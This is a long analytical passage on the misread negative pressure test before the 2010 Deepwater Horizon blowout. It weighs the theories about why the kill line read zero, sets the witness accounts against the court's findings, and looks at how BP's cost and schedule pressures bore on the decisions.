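There are simpler ways for the spacer to block a narrow line. Its solid particles can jam together and form a bridge, or the fluid can stiffen like gelatine when it stands still, or it can be too thick for a modest pressure to move. The crew may have drawn spacer into the kill line themselves, since the bleed just before six pulled fluid up the line from around the preventer. BP estimated that three barrels of spacer could have entered, enough to fill 150 feet. That implies a line about four and a half inches across, but Bartlit's team gives the diameter as 3 1/16 inches, at which three barrels would fill about 330 feet.

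The plug could have stopped the flow by holding back much less than 1,400 psi. Smith thought 100 to 200 psi of resistance would have been enough, and Transocean's calculations suggest why. One of the cases they model has 1,400 psi on the drill pipe and spacer filling the casing from the blowout preventer down to 8,367 feet. Because the spacer is much heavier than the seawater in the drill pipe, it offsets most of the 1,400 psi. The pressure left at the wellhead is 2,364 psi, only 120 psi more than the seawater in the kill line exerts there. Even a clear kill line would therefore have shown only 120 psi at the rig while the well leaked freely.

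It is uncertain whether there was that much spacer below the preventer. The 100 barrels Transocean estimates would have filled two-thirds of the space between the drill pipe and the casing, and the 50 barrels BP thinks leaked past the ring would have filled the rest if they were additional. On this account, Bartlit's team overstates its case when it writes that a clear kill line would have shown the same 1,400 psi as the drill pipe, because that is true only if seawater filled the whole path between them.

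However, a full column of spacer is hard to reconcile with the bleed shortly before six, when the drill pipe pressure fell nearly to zero while the kill line was still flowing. With spacer filling the casing, the drill pipe pressure should have stayed at least 1,280 psi above the kill line pressure. Unless the witnesses have the order of events wrong, the fluids on the two sides must have weighed about the same by then, and something must have blocked the kill line afterwards. BP took the spurting at the end of that bleed as a sign that solids were plugging the line.

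A large amount of spacer would also have weakened the test. As Bartlit's team points out, its weight on the cement would have offset part of the load the test was meant to apply. If spacer filled the casing down to 8,367 feet, it would have put back about 1,280 of the 2,350 psi that BP intended to remove. Even an accurate zero on the kill line would then have shown only that the cement could withstand a little less than half the planned load. The crew also removed the spacer when they emptied the riser later that evening.

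There are other possible explanations for the zero reading. BP suggested that someone had left a valve closed, either where the kill line joins the preventer or when the crew redirected the line to a small measuring tank. The valve at the preventer had been open minutes earlier, so someone would have had to close it and forget about it almost immediately. Transocean blamed mud, calculating that 22 barrels had never left the kill line during the preparations. It did not share the calculation with Bartlit's team, and Smith thought that both the volumes pumped and the pressures afterwards indicated that the line was full of seawater. Two members of BP's Macondo team, John Guide and Brian Morel, suggested gas hydrates, ice-like solids that form when gas meets cold water under pressure. Nobody has produced evidence that gas had reached the preventer that early.

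When engineers cut the kill line in May 2010, before an attempt to plug the well from above, they found no blockage at the cut and none when they pumped through the line. By then more than a month had passed since the test, and the well had blown out. A plug of gel or loose solids could easily have cleared, so the finding is only weak evidence against the theory that spacer blocked the line.

The investigations differ in how sure they are about what blocked the kill line. BP's report lists the plugged line and the closed valve as possible causes without favouring either. Bartlit's team leans towards spacer but writes that "the exact reason may never be known". The court went furthest, calling spacer the most likely cause. Whatever had blocked the line, the men could have known that evening that the two gauges disagreed.

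### Checks that would have separated the explanations

All of the following were within reach of the crew, and none needed equipment that was not already on the rig.

- **Flush out the spacer and start again.** Clearing the spacer with more seawater and repeating the test would not have taken long. That afternoon the crew had pumped about 800 barrels in roughly an hour. By Transocean's figures the space to be cleared holds about 150, so the flushing would have taken ten or fifteen minutes, plus the time to bleed and watch. With seawater on both sides, the gauges would have had to agree. Opening the preventer would also have put the riser's mud back on the well, which stops a leak. Guide later said that he would have expected the crew to do this once spacer had leaked past the ring.
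- **Leave the drill pipe open and watch it.** The men watched the open kill line for thirty minutes. They could have done the same with the line that had pressure on it. A sound well would have given back about four barrels and stopped, and a leaking one would have kept flowing.
- **Pump a little into the kill line with everything shut.** Half a barrel should raise the pressure in a closed well by about 180 psi. If both gauges rose, the lines were connected, and if only the kill line rose, it was blocked. The crew did pump a small amount into this line before the final watch, to make sure that it was full.
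- **Go over the valves.** Someone could have traced the path from the well to the measuring tank and operated each valve in turn. This would have dealt with BP's closed-valve theory.
- **Work out the expected numbers.** Murry Sepulvado told Bartlit's team that crews should always calculate the expected volumes beforehand. Against a figure of three to five barrels, the 15 that came back would have been hard to pass over.
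- **Look up the rig's earlier tests.** The Horizon had run negative tests through the drill pipe, with the preventer closed, on two earlier wells, Kodiak and Tiber. If the bladder effect was as common as its supporters believed, it should have left similar readings there.

Flushing out the spacer would have been the most useful check because it would have removed the main source of confusion for every explanation. The other checks would mostly have helped distinguish between explanations while leaving the spacer in place. Of these, watching the open drill pipe would have come closest to settling whether the cement leaked, and it would have suited men who thought of the test as a question of whether the well flowed.

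### How much doubt the theory could remove

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far the bladder effect could have explained the test readings, even if the men had good reason to take it seriously. Nobody on the rig made such an estimate, and the investigations do not include one.

Suppose that before the test the odds are 10 to 1 that the cement is good, so the chance of failure is 1 in 11, or about 9%. That is generous for this cement job. Suppose also that failed cement would produce a reading like the one on the drill pipe 90 times in 100, and good cement once in 100, through some fault in the equipment. The reading is then 90 times likelier if the cement has failed. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of failure by this ratio:

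odds of failure = 1/10 × 90 = 9 to 1

The chance that the cement has failed is now 90%.

Now give the bladder effect an even chance of being real, and assume that if it is real, it produces this reading on every sound well. The chance of seeing the reading with good cement goes up from 0.01 to:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

For someone who half-believes in the bladder effect, the reading is only about 1.8 times (0.9 / 0.505) as likely with failed cement as with sound cement. The odds of failure are then 0.18 to 1, or a chance of about 15%, down from 90%. About one well in seven would still be open to the oil and gas, which is far too many to justify removing the mud when the cement is the only other barrier.

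The 15% is also higher than the 9% from before the test. Someone completely certain of the bladder effect would arrive at about 8%, close to the original 9%, because a reading that appears on good and bad wells alike carries almost no information. On these assumptions, the theory could at most make the test uninformative. The reading would still not be evidence that the cement was sound, so the well would still have needed a test.

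The zero reading on the kill line does not show that the test succeeded. A blocked line reads zero whether the cement is good or bad, and the disagreement between the gauges was a reason to think the line was blocked.

The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If they were 100 to 1 in favour of the cement, the same reading would give a 47% chance that the cement had failed if the bladder effect is ruled out, and just under 2% if the effect has an even chance of being real. Bartlit's team thinks the men began by assuming the cement job had succeeded, and someone that confident could have accepted the bladder effect as a sufficient explanation. But the test was meant to check that assumption, and because repeating it would have taken perhaps an hour or two of rig time, even a 2% chance of failure justified a repeat.

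## What witnesses, interview notes and the courts say about the decision

Six men discussed the 1,400 psi reading in the drill shack on the evening of 20 April. Robert Kaluza, Donald Vidrine and Lee Lambert worked for BP and survived. Jason Anderson, Dewey Revette and Steve Curtis, the assistant driller, worked for Transocean and died that night. Everything known about their conversation comes from the three BP men.

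Lambert testified under oath, at a hearing and again at the 2013 trial. Kaluza's and Vidrine's accounts come from notes that BP's investigators took soon after the blowout, and from one email by Kaluza. Transocean has challenged all three accounts. Fred Bartlit's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the accounts agreed with one another, and had no testimony or document that contradicted them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected witnesses, because all three men worked for BP and an explanation that came from a contractor's supervisor made all of them look better.

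### The discussion in the drill shack

People on the rig could see something was wrong well before the 1,400 psi reading. At about 5:10 p.m., when the fluid level in the riser was falling, the drill shack was packed. The night crew was arriving, and Jimmy Harrell and Randy Ezell, Transocean's two senior men on the rig, were showing visiting executives around. Daun Winslow, a Transocean executive, noticed that the drilling crew was confused about something, and when the group moved on he asked Harrell and Ezell to stay and help. Harrell then had the crew tighten the annular preventer.

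Kaluza seems to have missed much of this. By his own account, he left the rig floor after the three o'clock safety meeting, did calculations for the cement plug in his office, and came back while the crew was refilling the riser. If so, he did not see the high pressure at the start, the readings on the two gauges diverging, or the first bleed. Ezell's testimony, however, suggests that he may have been there for some of it. Kaluza's latest performance review had criticised him for spending too little time on the rig floor.

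Shortly before six, according to one witness, Kaluza told the crew to bleed the well through the kill line. "Let's open the kill line and see what happens," he reportedly said. He went to talk to Vidrine, who was about to take over the shift, and they returned to the rig floor together. The drill pipe pressure climbed to 1,400 psi, and this time the men treated it as a problem.

According to BP's notes, Anderson attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect" or "annular compressibility" and told the two well site leaders, "Bob and Don, this happens all the time." Revette said he had seen it too. Lambert asked about it and accepted the answer, but later testified that, on reflection, the explanation did not make sense. At the trial he added that he had also asked Kaluza whether such an effect was possible, and that Kaluza had said it was.

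Others had good reason to trust Anderson. He and Murry Sepulvado, a BP well site leader, had devised the method the Horizon used for its earlier negative tests at Kodiak and Tiber. Kaluza told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real.

Vidrine was harder to satisfy and insisted on a new test through the kill line because, he said, BP's latest permit named that line. Bartlit's team did not think this could be his only reason. The crew had already run the first test on the drill pipe without worrying about the permit, and BP had also departed from the permit by combining the test with the replacement of the mud. Ezell testified that Vidrine "wasn't happy with the results from the first test". But neither Vidrine nor anyone else called that test a failure when they set it aside and ran another.

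While the crew watched the kill line, Vidrine kept bringing up the pressure on the drill pipe. He told BP's investigators that he talked about it for so long that the Transocean men found it funny. According to Kaluza, the bladder effect was first used to explain why the pressure came back after the bleed, and then to explain how the drill pipe could show 1,400 psi when nothing was coming out of the kill line. Vidrine accepted the test at 7:55, and there is no evidence that anyone disagreed. Harrell, who was not on the rig floor when the men interpreted the results, thought that even the first test had passed.

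Five days after the blowout, Kaluza sent BP's managers his written defence of the theory. Patrick O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, who had been aboard the Horizon when it exploded, replied with only question marks, more than 500 of them. At the trial, O'Bryan said he still did not understand what Kaluza had been trying to describe. Kaluza also told BP's investigators that the test results had been "rock solid".

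Kaluza had reason to defend himself, so his email is not fully reliable evidence of what he thought that night. But if he had only wanted an excuse, he would probably have chosen a more convincing one. The email reads more as though he believed the theory and expected engineers to agree with him.

### Where the accounts conflict

Bartlit's team reported in 2011, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana published its findings in 2014, after a trial. Both found that the test failed and that the men accepted it anyway, but they differ on several points about who did what.

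| Point | Bartlit's team | The court |
|---|---|---|
| Who first proposed the bladder effect | Transocean's crew, chiefly Anderson | More likely Kaluza |
| Why the test moved to the kill line | The permit, and probably Vidrine's doubts about the first test | Vidrine ordered it; the permit's wording hardly matters |
| Who rang whom at 8:52 p.m. | Hafle rang the rig to ask how the work was going | Quotes BP's notes, in which Vidrine rang Hafle about testing a cement plug |
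| Whether Vidrine mentioned the drill pipe pressure | Uncertain, because the accounts differ | Yes |
| What Hafle replied | "Check the line up", if he was told of the pressure | In effect, that the test could not count as a success |
| How the call affected the outcome | Draws no conclusion | It left 36 minutes in which to save the well |

The Transocean crew normally ran the test on the drill pipe, but BP told them to switch to the kill line. The court also found that nobody would have misread the test if they had stayed on the drill pipe, a conclusion Bartlit's team did not draw. One of BP's own experts, Dr Bourgoyne, said the same as the court. This is hard to dispute, since the drill pipe would still have shown 1,400 psi and there would have been no zero reading from the kill line to set against it.

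### Who thought of the bladder effect

Bartlit's team wrote that experienced members of the Transocean crew suggested and argued for the "bladder effect" theory, and that the well site leaders deferred to them. The court acknowledged the evidence for this. Lambert testified at the trial that Anderson was the first to offer the explanation, though perhaps not under that name, and the notes of both well site leaders also name Anderson.

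The court still inferred that the theory "more than likely originated with Mr. Kaluza", for three reasons. When Lambert asked Kaluza whether the effect was possible, Kaluza vouched for it. Kaluza's email explained the effect in more detail than Anderson had, by Lambert's account. The email also did not mention Anderson as the source.

This is weak evidence for the inference. Someone who accepted a colleague's explanation on Tuesday evening could easily have worked it out in more detail by Sunday, and would have had no particular need to credit the colleague in an email about well pressure. One sworn witness and two sets of interview notes count against the inference. Most likely, Anderson offered the idea and Kaluza, one of the two men with the authority to reject it, endorsed it when Lambert asked. This account fits all the testimony and most of what the court relied on, but nobody can check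 it because Anderson, Revette and Curtis are dead.

The court spent little time on who proposed the theory because its verdict did not depend on the answer. BP's well site leaders had the final say, and in the court's view they should have known the theory was wrong whoever proposed it. Calvin Barnhill, Transocean's expert, argued that if the BP men's account was true, it only showed that they had relied too much on the drilling crew. His point holds even though he testified for the crew's employer, because the well site leaders could have called engineers in Houston.

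### The telephone call at 8:52

Witnesses also disagree about whether BP's well site leaders called anyone during the test. Chris Pleasant, a rig crew member, testified that Kaluza called John Guide, who ran the Macondo operation from Houston, after the first test. Guide denied it. Telephone logs show several calls from Guide to the rig that evening, none longer than five minutes. Guide said he was asking how the executives' visit was going, and that he would have expected a call given the pressure readings.

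Brian Morel, one of the well's designers, told BP's investigators that the plan was to contact Guide if the negative test was unsuccessful. This left the men on the rig to decide whether they had a result worth reporting, and once they had persuaded themselves that the test had passed, they had no reason under the plan to call him.

The one call about the test came an hour late. In a pretrial filing, the United States (2012) cited a telephone log showing that Vidrine and Mark Hafle, the senior drilling engineer in Houston, spoke from 8:52 to 9:02. BP calculated that oil and gas began to enter the well at 8:52, as the call began.

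The fullest record of what Hafle and Vidrine said is the notes from BP's interview with Hafle on 8 July 2010, which his own lawyers and a BP lawyer attended. According to the notes, Vidrine rang to discuss how to test the uppermost cement plug, then mentioned the negative test. He said the kill line had shown zero but there was still pressure on the drill pipe. Hafle replied that a properly lined-up test could not give both readings, and suggested that there might be trapped pressure in the line or a valve in the wrong position. Vidrine said he was fully satisfied and had watched the kill line for thirty minutes without seeing a drip. Hafle did not pursue it. He told the interviewers that he lacked the full context and was not sure which of the two tests Vidrine meant.

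Other notes differ on what Vidrine told Hafle. In one, Vidrine called the test "squirrelly" but told Hafle not to worry about the 1,400 psi, because "if there had been a kick in the well we would have seen it". In another, Vidrine did not mention the drill pipe pressure. Bartlit's team did not settle the matter. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen, so he could have seen the test pressures whatever Vidrine told him.

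The court accepted Hafle's version and was probably right to on the main point, because people rarely invent stories that make both themselves and their employer look bad. The account gives Hafle some credit for raising the objection, but it also shows him dropping it while the well was starting to flow. It harms BP too, and BP's own investigators wrote it down.

According to the court, Hafle "expressly told Vidrine" that the test could not be considered a success, which goes a little further than the notes. In the notes, Hafle remarks on how the test was lined up, then makes two suggestions for finding the fault. His remark implies that Vidrine had no valid result, because a test with a valve in the wrong position proves nothing. But Vidrine may have taken this only as a tip about checking a valve.

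### Thirty-six minutes

The court treated the call as a last chance to save the well. One BP expert estimated that the gas did not get past the blowout preventer until about 9:38, 36 minutes after the call ended. To repeat the test, the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer around the drill pipe. The court found that those steps alone would have shut in the well. The crew could then have discovered the leak and pumped heavy mud back in.

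The crew may have had slightly less time. According to the United States, Barnhill had testified that shutting in the well by 9:31 or 9:32 would have changed the outcome, and BP had come to agree. Even by that estimate, the crew had about half an hour to shut in the well, which takes less than a minute.

Vidrine could have spoken up without interrupting the work, because the crew had already stopped the pumps at 9:08 to check that the next fluid was clean enough to put into the sea. It was his job to approve the result, and at 9:14 he ordered them to start pumping again. There is no evidence that he told the Transocean crew about his conversation with Hafle. BP's own drilling expert, J.J. Azar, told the government's lawyers that he knew of no warning that either man gave to anyone after the call.

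The report BP published in September 2010 did not mention the call and stated that the investigators had found no evidence that the men on the rig "consulted anyone outside their team about the pressure abnormality". The court called this "patently false", because BP's investigators had interviewed Hafle two months earlier and had the notes. Mark Bly, who led the inquiry, testified that they left the call out because it came after the men had accepted the test. Steve Robinson, a member of his team, said he did not see the call as a cause, since nobody interpreted the test during it.

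The court rejected both explanations and inferred that the team had left the call out "to avoid casting further blame on BP". Bly's reason might justify leaving the call out of a chapter on how the men read the test, but not the sentence about consulting nobody, which an informed reader would take to mean that no engineer on shore had heard about the pressure in time. The omission also matters because BP's investigators produced most of the evidence on what Kaluza and Vidrine thought, though their notes seem more reliable than their choice of what to publish.

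### Was the result ambiguous?

Bartlit's team wrote that the readings "were not ambiguous". The experts at the trial agreed, saying that the criteria for a successful test are easy to understand and well known in the industry. Richard Heenan, the government's expert, called it a "pass-fail" test. Barnhill said that when the evidence points both ways, "the tie goes to the failed test".

Azar, on BP's side, was asked whether it was basic knowledge that a test cannot succeed with 1,400 psi on the drill pipe and zero on the kill line. He answered, "You can't get any more basic than that," and said he expected his undergraduates to know it. Experts for three opposing parties agreed, and BP had nothing obvious to gain from Azar's answer.

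The behaviour of the men on the rig, however, suggests that they cared about getting the test right. They spent three hours on a test that should have been quick. The court found that the Transocean crew was attentive and took the test seriously, and it gave little weight to Vidrine's story about the crew laughing at him. Lambert described detailed discussions, and the well data showed the crew trying to find the cause of some odd readings. Vidrine kept bringing up the pressure. The men were also standing directly above the well, so they had a strong personal reason to care whether it was sealed.

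Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test. The most detailed instructions on the rig came from a mud engineer, who had listed how much fluid to pump. Kaluza told BP's investigators, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." When Hafle spoke to Kaluza by phone that afternoon, he got the impression that Kaluza was not really clear about the procedure, but neither man seems to have tried to clarify it during the call.

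The test had failed under the industry's rule, and anyone applying the rule would have seen that at once. The men in the drill shack were trying to explain the pressure, and once they had an explanation, they used it to decide the result. Their long discussion is good evidence that they were sincere, but it does little to show that the result was ambiguous, because under the rule their doubts alone were enough to fail the test.

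Judge Barbier excused the crew for missing the slight pressure rise at 9:01, partly because a rise does not always indicate a kick. He noted that the International Association of Drilling Contractors lists a fall in drill pipe pressure as the warning sign. He called it "debatable" whether the crew should have noticed the next signal, between 9:08 and 9:14, but found that they should have.

He also thought BP's acceptance of the test had probably left people on the rig believing that the cement had safely sealed the well. If so, the misread test made the later signals easier to miss.

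He made no such allowance for the test, reasoning that a misreading is less likely to be an "honest mistake" because contradictory results count as a failure.

### The guilty pleas and the finding of gross negligence

BP and Transocean had both admitted fault before the civil trial began. In November 2012 BP Exploration & Production, the subsidiary that held most of the lease, agreed to plead guilty to crimes including eleven counts of manslaughter. It admitted that its well site leaders had "negligently supervised" the negative pressure test, despite "multiple indications" that the well was not secure, and had failed to alert engineers on shore. Transocean Deepwater, which employed the rig's crew, signed its own plea agreement in January 2013. It admitted that it and BP had taken no further steps to find the source of the abnormal pressure, which nobody had correctly explained.

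BP's admission about the engineers on shore refers to the test itself, so it does not contradict the later call to Hafle. But like BP's earlier report, it does not mention the call.

In the civil case, the US government sought penalties under the Clean Water Act, which sets a higher maximum if a spill results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The government defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances required, while BP's definition came close to recklessness, which is harder to prove. The court found that the handling of the negative pressure test met both definitions.

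The court relied mainly on two points. First, repeating the test was an "extremely light burden" compared with the deaths and damage that a mistake could cause. Second, Vidrine and Hafle should have been unusually careful because of what they already knew. Both were aware of the trouble with the float collar. Hafle told BP's investigators that the cement design was on the "ragged edge" and that he had expected a bad cement job, so the judge found his silence after the call "inexplicable."

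The finding of recklessness did not require Vidrine to have known that the well was leaking. Under the legal definition the court used, someone is reckless if he sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, or if he knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to the risk but does not realise how serious it is. The court found that Vidrine "likely knew" such facts before he spoke to Hafle and "absolutely knew" them afterwards. He could have met this standard while believing in the bladder effect.

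The court named Vidrine and Hafle in this finding but not Kaluza, although it had just concluded that the theory was probably his. It was Vidrine who accepted the test, spoke to Hafle and ordered the pumps back on.

### How the court divided the fault

The court held BP 67% responsible for the blowout, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%. These figures cover the whole accident, including the missed signals after the test and the poorly maintained blowout preventer. They are a judge's estimate, not a calculation, of how much each company's failures mattered. The court noted that dividing fault is not a matter of counting errors.

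The court blamed both BP and Transocean for the misread test but gave no percentages for that error alone. It blamed BP more because BP had the final say on the result and had engineers on shore who could help. BP had also chosen the unusual spacer that, in the court's view, blocked the kill line, and it had moved the test onto that line. Another reason was that the Transocean crew never heard what Hafle had told Vidrine. Transocean shared the blame because its crew ran the test, and BP could not have forced them to go on if they had objected.

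The court considered the conduct of BP's employees bad enough to justify punitive damages, which go beyond compensating victims to punish the defendant, but it did not award them. Federal courts in Louisiana must follow a rule that a company generally pays such damages under maritime law only if the misconduct came from its policy or from an official who makes policy, and neither Vidrine nor Hafle was such an official. The judge objected to this result, writing that somebody at BP had to decide whether the test had passed and that the person's rank should have "little legal significance".

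BP moved to amend the findings, challenging testimony by Dr Gene Beck, an expert for Halliburton, that the casing had been under so much stress that it broke when the crew tried to convert the float collar. BP said that the court had excluded this testimony during the trial. It asked the court to blame Halliburton's cement instead and divide the fault again, or else grant a new trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order [As to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings, Etc.]* (2014) denied the motion that November. The judge wrote that BP's own lawyer had drawn out the testimony in cross-examination and that BP had not objected at the time.

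Even if the court had granted BP's motion, its finding on the test would have stood. The court had found gross negligence based on the misreading of the test alone and, separately, on a series of lesser failures taken together, from the drilling of the last hundred feet to the choice of spacer. BP's motion challenged only the second ground.

### The cases against Kaluza and Vidrine

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the decision, but no individual was convicted of that crime. Federal prosecutors charged both well site leaders, Vidrine and Kaluza, with manslaughter and a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act in November 2012. A judge threw out half of the manslaughter charges, and prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge in February 2016.

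Kaluza's acquittal does not contradict the civil findings. A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil judge needs only to find a claim more likely than not. The finding of recklessness also did not name Kaluza. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict could mean that the jurors thought Kaluza's belief in the bladder effect was reasonable, that they held Vidrine responsible for the final decision, or that they were not sure.

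The civil trial was much better suited to questions about the test than to questions about the men. It could establish what the gauges showed, what the industry's rule was and who had the authority to apply it, because there were records and opposing lawyers questioned the experts. Azar's concessions came from that questioning. But a judge relies on the evidence the parties choose to present, as BP found when its own cross-examination brought in testimony it later wanted removed.

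The judge had very little evidence of what the men believed. Neither Vidrine nor Hafle testified, and Anderson, Revette and Curtis were dead. The legal test was what a reasonable well site leader would have understood, so the judge did not have to decide whether the bladder effect explanation had convinced Vidrine at 7:55 or he merely had no objections left.

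## What budgets, schedules and emails show about cost pressure

When the men in the drill shack accepted the test at 7:55 p.m., the well was weeks late and tens of millions of dollars over budget. BP kept detailed records of each day's costs, so the pressure to save time and money is well documented. It is much harder to show that this pressure influenced the men's decision.

### The budget and the delay

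BP shared the cost of Macondo with two partners, Anadarko and MOEX, and needed their approval for its spending. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) lists four requests. BP asked for $96.1 million in August 2009, $27.9 million in January 2010, $27 million in March, and $3.5 million on 14 April to set the production casing and close the well. The partners approved all four, bringing the total to $154.5 million, about $58 million over the original plan.

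The $58 million is the approved overspend. BP had spent more than $142 million by the time of the blowout, according to Fred Bartlit's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, so the actual overspend was about $46 million and up to $12 million of the approved money remained. The largest single expense was the rig, at about $533,000 a day. By 13 April BP had paid Transocean about $68 million for it, half of the well's cost to that date.

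Accounts of the delay differ because they count from different dates. When the Deepwater Horizon arrived at Macondo, BP planned to keep it there for about 45 days. Bartlit's team found that the well had fallen at least 38 days behind schedule. BP had also told the regulator that the rig would reach its next job, the Nile well, by 8 March. By 20 April, it was 43 days late for that job.

Much of the delay came from the well itself. On 8 March the crew did not notice a kick for about half an hour. The drill pipe then stuck, and they had to cut it and drill around the abandoned stretch. Mark Hafle, the senior drilling engineer, estimated that the well had taken about 70 days per 10,000 feet, while BP's threshold for the slowest tenth of comparable wells was 58.7. Macondo was also in the worst tenth for total cost and for "non-productive time", the hours when work on the well does not advance.

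Nile and the well after it, Kaskida, added deadlines. BP had to plug Nile by 2 July, and it could lose the Kaskida lease if it didn't start work there by 16 May. On 20 April, the day of the test, it asked the regulator for more time at Kaskida. Merrick Kelley, who led BP's subsea wells team, had written to the engineer Brian Morel that he knew "you all are under pressure to finish Macondo" because of the two wells. But earlier in the year, BP had worried that the rig would sit idle because a special wellhead for Kaskida was late, and David Sims, its drilling and completions operations manager, had looked for extra work for the rig. Bartlit's team concluded that the next wells added little to the pressure already there, which seems right.

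### What BP measured and rewarded

BP asked its engineers to aim for the "technical limit", meaning the time a well would take if everything went perfectly. The rig had a database of the fastest times for each task, and every day somebody compared the crew's times with this "best of the best" data. A spreadsheet recorded non-productive hours and their causes. BP also priced about 10,000 items, from $15 for a cargo box to the daily hire of the rig.

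Senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000 on salaries above $200,000. BP based the bonuses partly on performance reviews, which considered drilling speed and spending against the approved budget, among other things. Early in 2010 Sims named delivering wells within their target times as the top priority for himself and for John Guide, who ran the Macondo operation. In 2009 Guide's supervisor had praised him for having "championed the every dollar counts culture", and Guide wrote of his own work that year that "[d]aily operational decisions now include the cost component".

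BP put safety first on its review forms but measured it mainly by recordable injuries and, for well site leaders, also by the number of safety meetings. Repeating a doubtful pressure test would not have improved either measure, and misreading one would not have hurt a leader's results unless the well blew out.

Although the managers' comments on the two well site leaders don't concern money, they are more relevant to what happened on 20 April than the bonuses are. Both men had to decide that evening whether a strange reading was worth a call to Houston. In 2009 the managers had praised Donald Vidrine for calling shore only when he needed to. They had also remarked that Robert Kaluza sometimes seemed to be trying too hard to impress the Houston office by having an answer to every question.

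BP's systems for managing risk also gave more weight to time and cost. The Macondo team's risk register, a list of what might go wrong and the consequences, covered only effects on time and cost, not safety. Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone used it once drilling began. Outside engineers had to review a well's plan before drilling. After that, BP required formal review only for departures from the approved plan, not for procedures such as temporary abandonment. After the Horizon took over in February, the team put only three decisions through this review, and the negative pressure test was not among them.

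### The savings made before the test

Bartlit's team listed nine decisions that raised the risk at Macondo when a less risky choice was available. Seven saved time, and the team could not tell whether the other two did. The list cannot show that cost drove BP's decisions in general, because the team chose the examples to illustrate a pattern and left out choices that took BP more time, such as spending days on measurements in the open hole before lowering the casing. The individual decisions are more informative, and emails or figures exist for several of them. The table lists the decisions that matter most for the test, along with the lockdown sleeve, which was not on the team's list.

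| Decision | What it saved | Who decided | Connection with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use leftover fluids as spacer | Disposal on shore | BP on shore | Probably blocked the kill line |
| Send the cement logging crew home | 10 to 12 hours, and up to about $528,000 | BP on shore | Left the test as the only check on the cement at the bottom |
| Use six centralizers, not 21 | About ten hours | BP on shore | Made a bad cement job more likely |
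| Have the Horizon fit the lockdown sleeve | 5.5 days, about $2.2 million | BP on shore | Led to the deep cement plug and the early removal of mud |
| Set no extra barrier | Some hours of rig time | BP on shore | Left the cement as the only physical barrier |
| Accept the test without repeating it | Probably an hour or two | BP, and perhaps Transocean, on the rig | The misreading itself |

BP used leftover fluids as spacer to avoid having to dispose of them on shore. Once the fluids had been pumped through the well, the crew could discharge them into the sea. Avoiding onshore disposal is also the most likely reason the crew used more than twice the normal quantity of spacer.

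BP reused leftover material in the cement for the production casing as well as in the spacer. The leftover cement came from Kodiak, the rig's previous well. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that BP had a financial incentive to use it, since BP had already paid for it and would otherwise have had to dispose of it, buy more and ship that to the rig. Halliburton, which recommended the reuse, had no such incentive. The old mix contained a chemical that breaks up bubbles, which made it a poor choice for a cement that depends on them. The court did not blame the blowout on the reuse.

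A crew makes a cement bond log by lowering an instrument into the casing to check the cement behind it. A team from the contractor Schlumberger was on the rig and ready to run one, but BP's engineers had decided they would need it only if mud leaked away during the cement job. They saw no losses and sent the team home. Gregg Walz, who led BP's drilling engineers, put the cost at about $128,000 for the log and $400,000 for Schlumberger's time. Schlumberger's estimate was under $200,000.

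The court acknowledged that companies often do without a log. But the equipment was already on the rig and BP knew of several reasons to doubt the cement, so the judge inferred, without direct documentary evidence, that BP's decision was "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money". He also found that a log would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place, and that the decision was a substantial cause of the blowout. Of all the savings, a court connected this one most directly with both money and the accident.

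Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Halliburton's modelling called for 21, and the rig had six. BP flew out 15 more, but Guide refused to use them. He said in an email that this was because they might catch on the way down and would take ten hours to install. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote to Morel on 16 April, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine".

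Critics of BP have often quoted that line, but the next one better shows his reasoning. Cocales wrote that he would rather have to repair the cement afterwards than get the casing stuck, and that Guide was "right on the risk/reward equation". He was weighing one technical risk against another, which was defensible if somebody then checked the cement, but BP sent away the people who could have done so. The court found that the missing centralizers did not cause the cement to fail, so the emails are better evidence of how the team thought than of what caused the accident.

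The largest saving with a figure attached, $2.2 million, came from the lockdown sleeve. BP first planned to have a cheaper rig install the sleeve later, but switched to the Horizon after someone calculated that this would save about 5.5 days of rig time. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement concluded that cost motivated the change. The sleeve was also the reason for the deep cement plug and the early removal of the mud, so the change helped leave the cement at the bottom as the well's only physical barrier.

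### "Dollars over safety"

The argument about money became public on 8 November 2010, when Bartlit presented his preliminary findings to the commission. Just after explaining that a rig like the Horizon cost a company like BP about $1.5 million a day in total, he said that "to date" his team had "not seen a single instance" in which "a human being made a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety". Facing South's *Oil spill commission's missing document adds insight to Gulf investigation* (2010) prints the passage at length. Bartlit also invited anyone with contrary evidence to send it.

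The news coverage treated this as close to an acquittal, and Bartlit complained that reporters had drawn "overarching conclusions". His own claim had also been narrower. *Money did not trump safety* (2010), a post on the blog Musings of Passing Stranger, quotes an Associated Press report in which he said that at such prices "money enters in", but that nobody had decided to "sell safety down the river for dollars on the rig that night". Most of the money-saving decisions were made on shore in the days and weeks before that night.

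The next morning William Reilly, one of the commission's two chairmen, qualified the finding further. In a statement that appears in The Maritime Executive's *Oil Spill Commission Update* (2012), he said that the investigators had not ruled out cost but were unwilling to attribute "mercenary motives to men who cannot speak for themselves". He also spoke of "what appeared to be a rush to completion at Macondo". Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who chaired a House energy committee, objected to the finding. He argued in The Hill's *Markey hits spill commission finding on BP cost-cutting* that when a company's culture favours cutting corners, a disaster can happen without anyone considering a trade-off.

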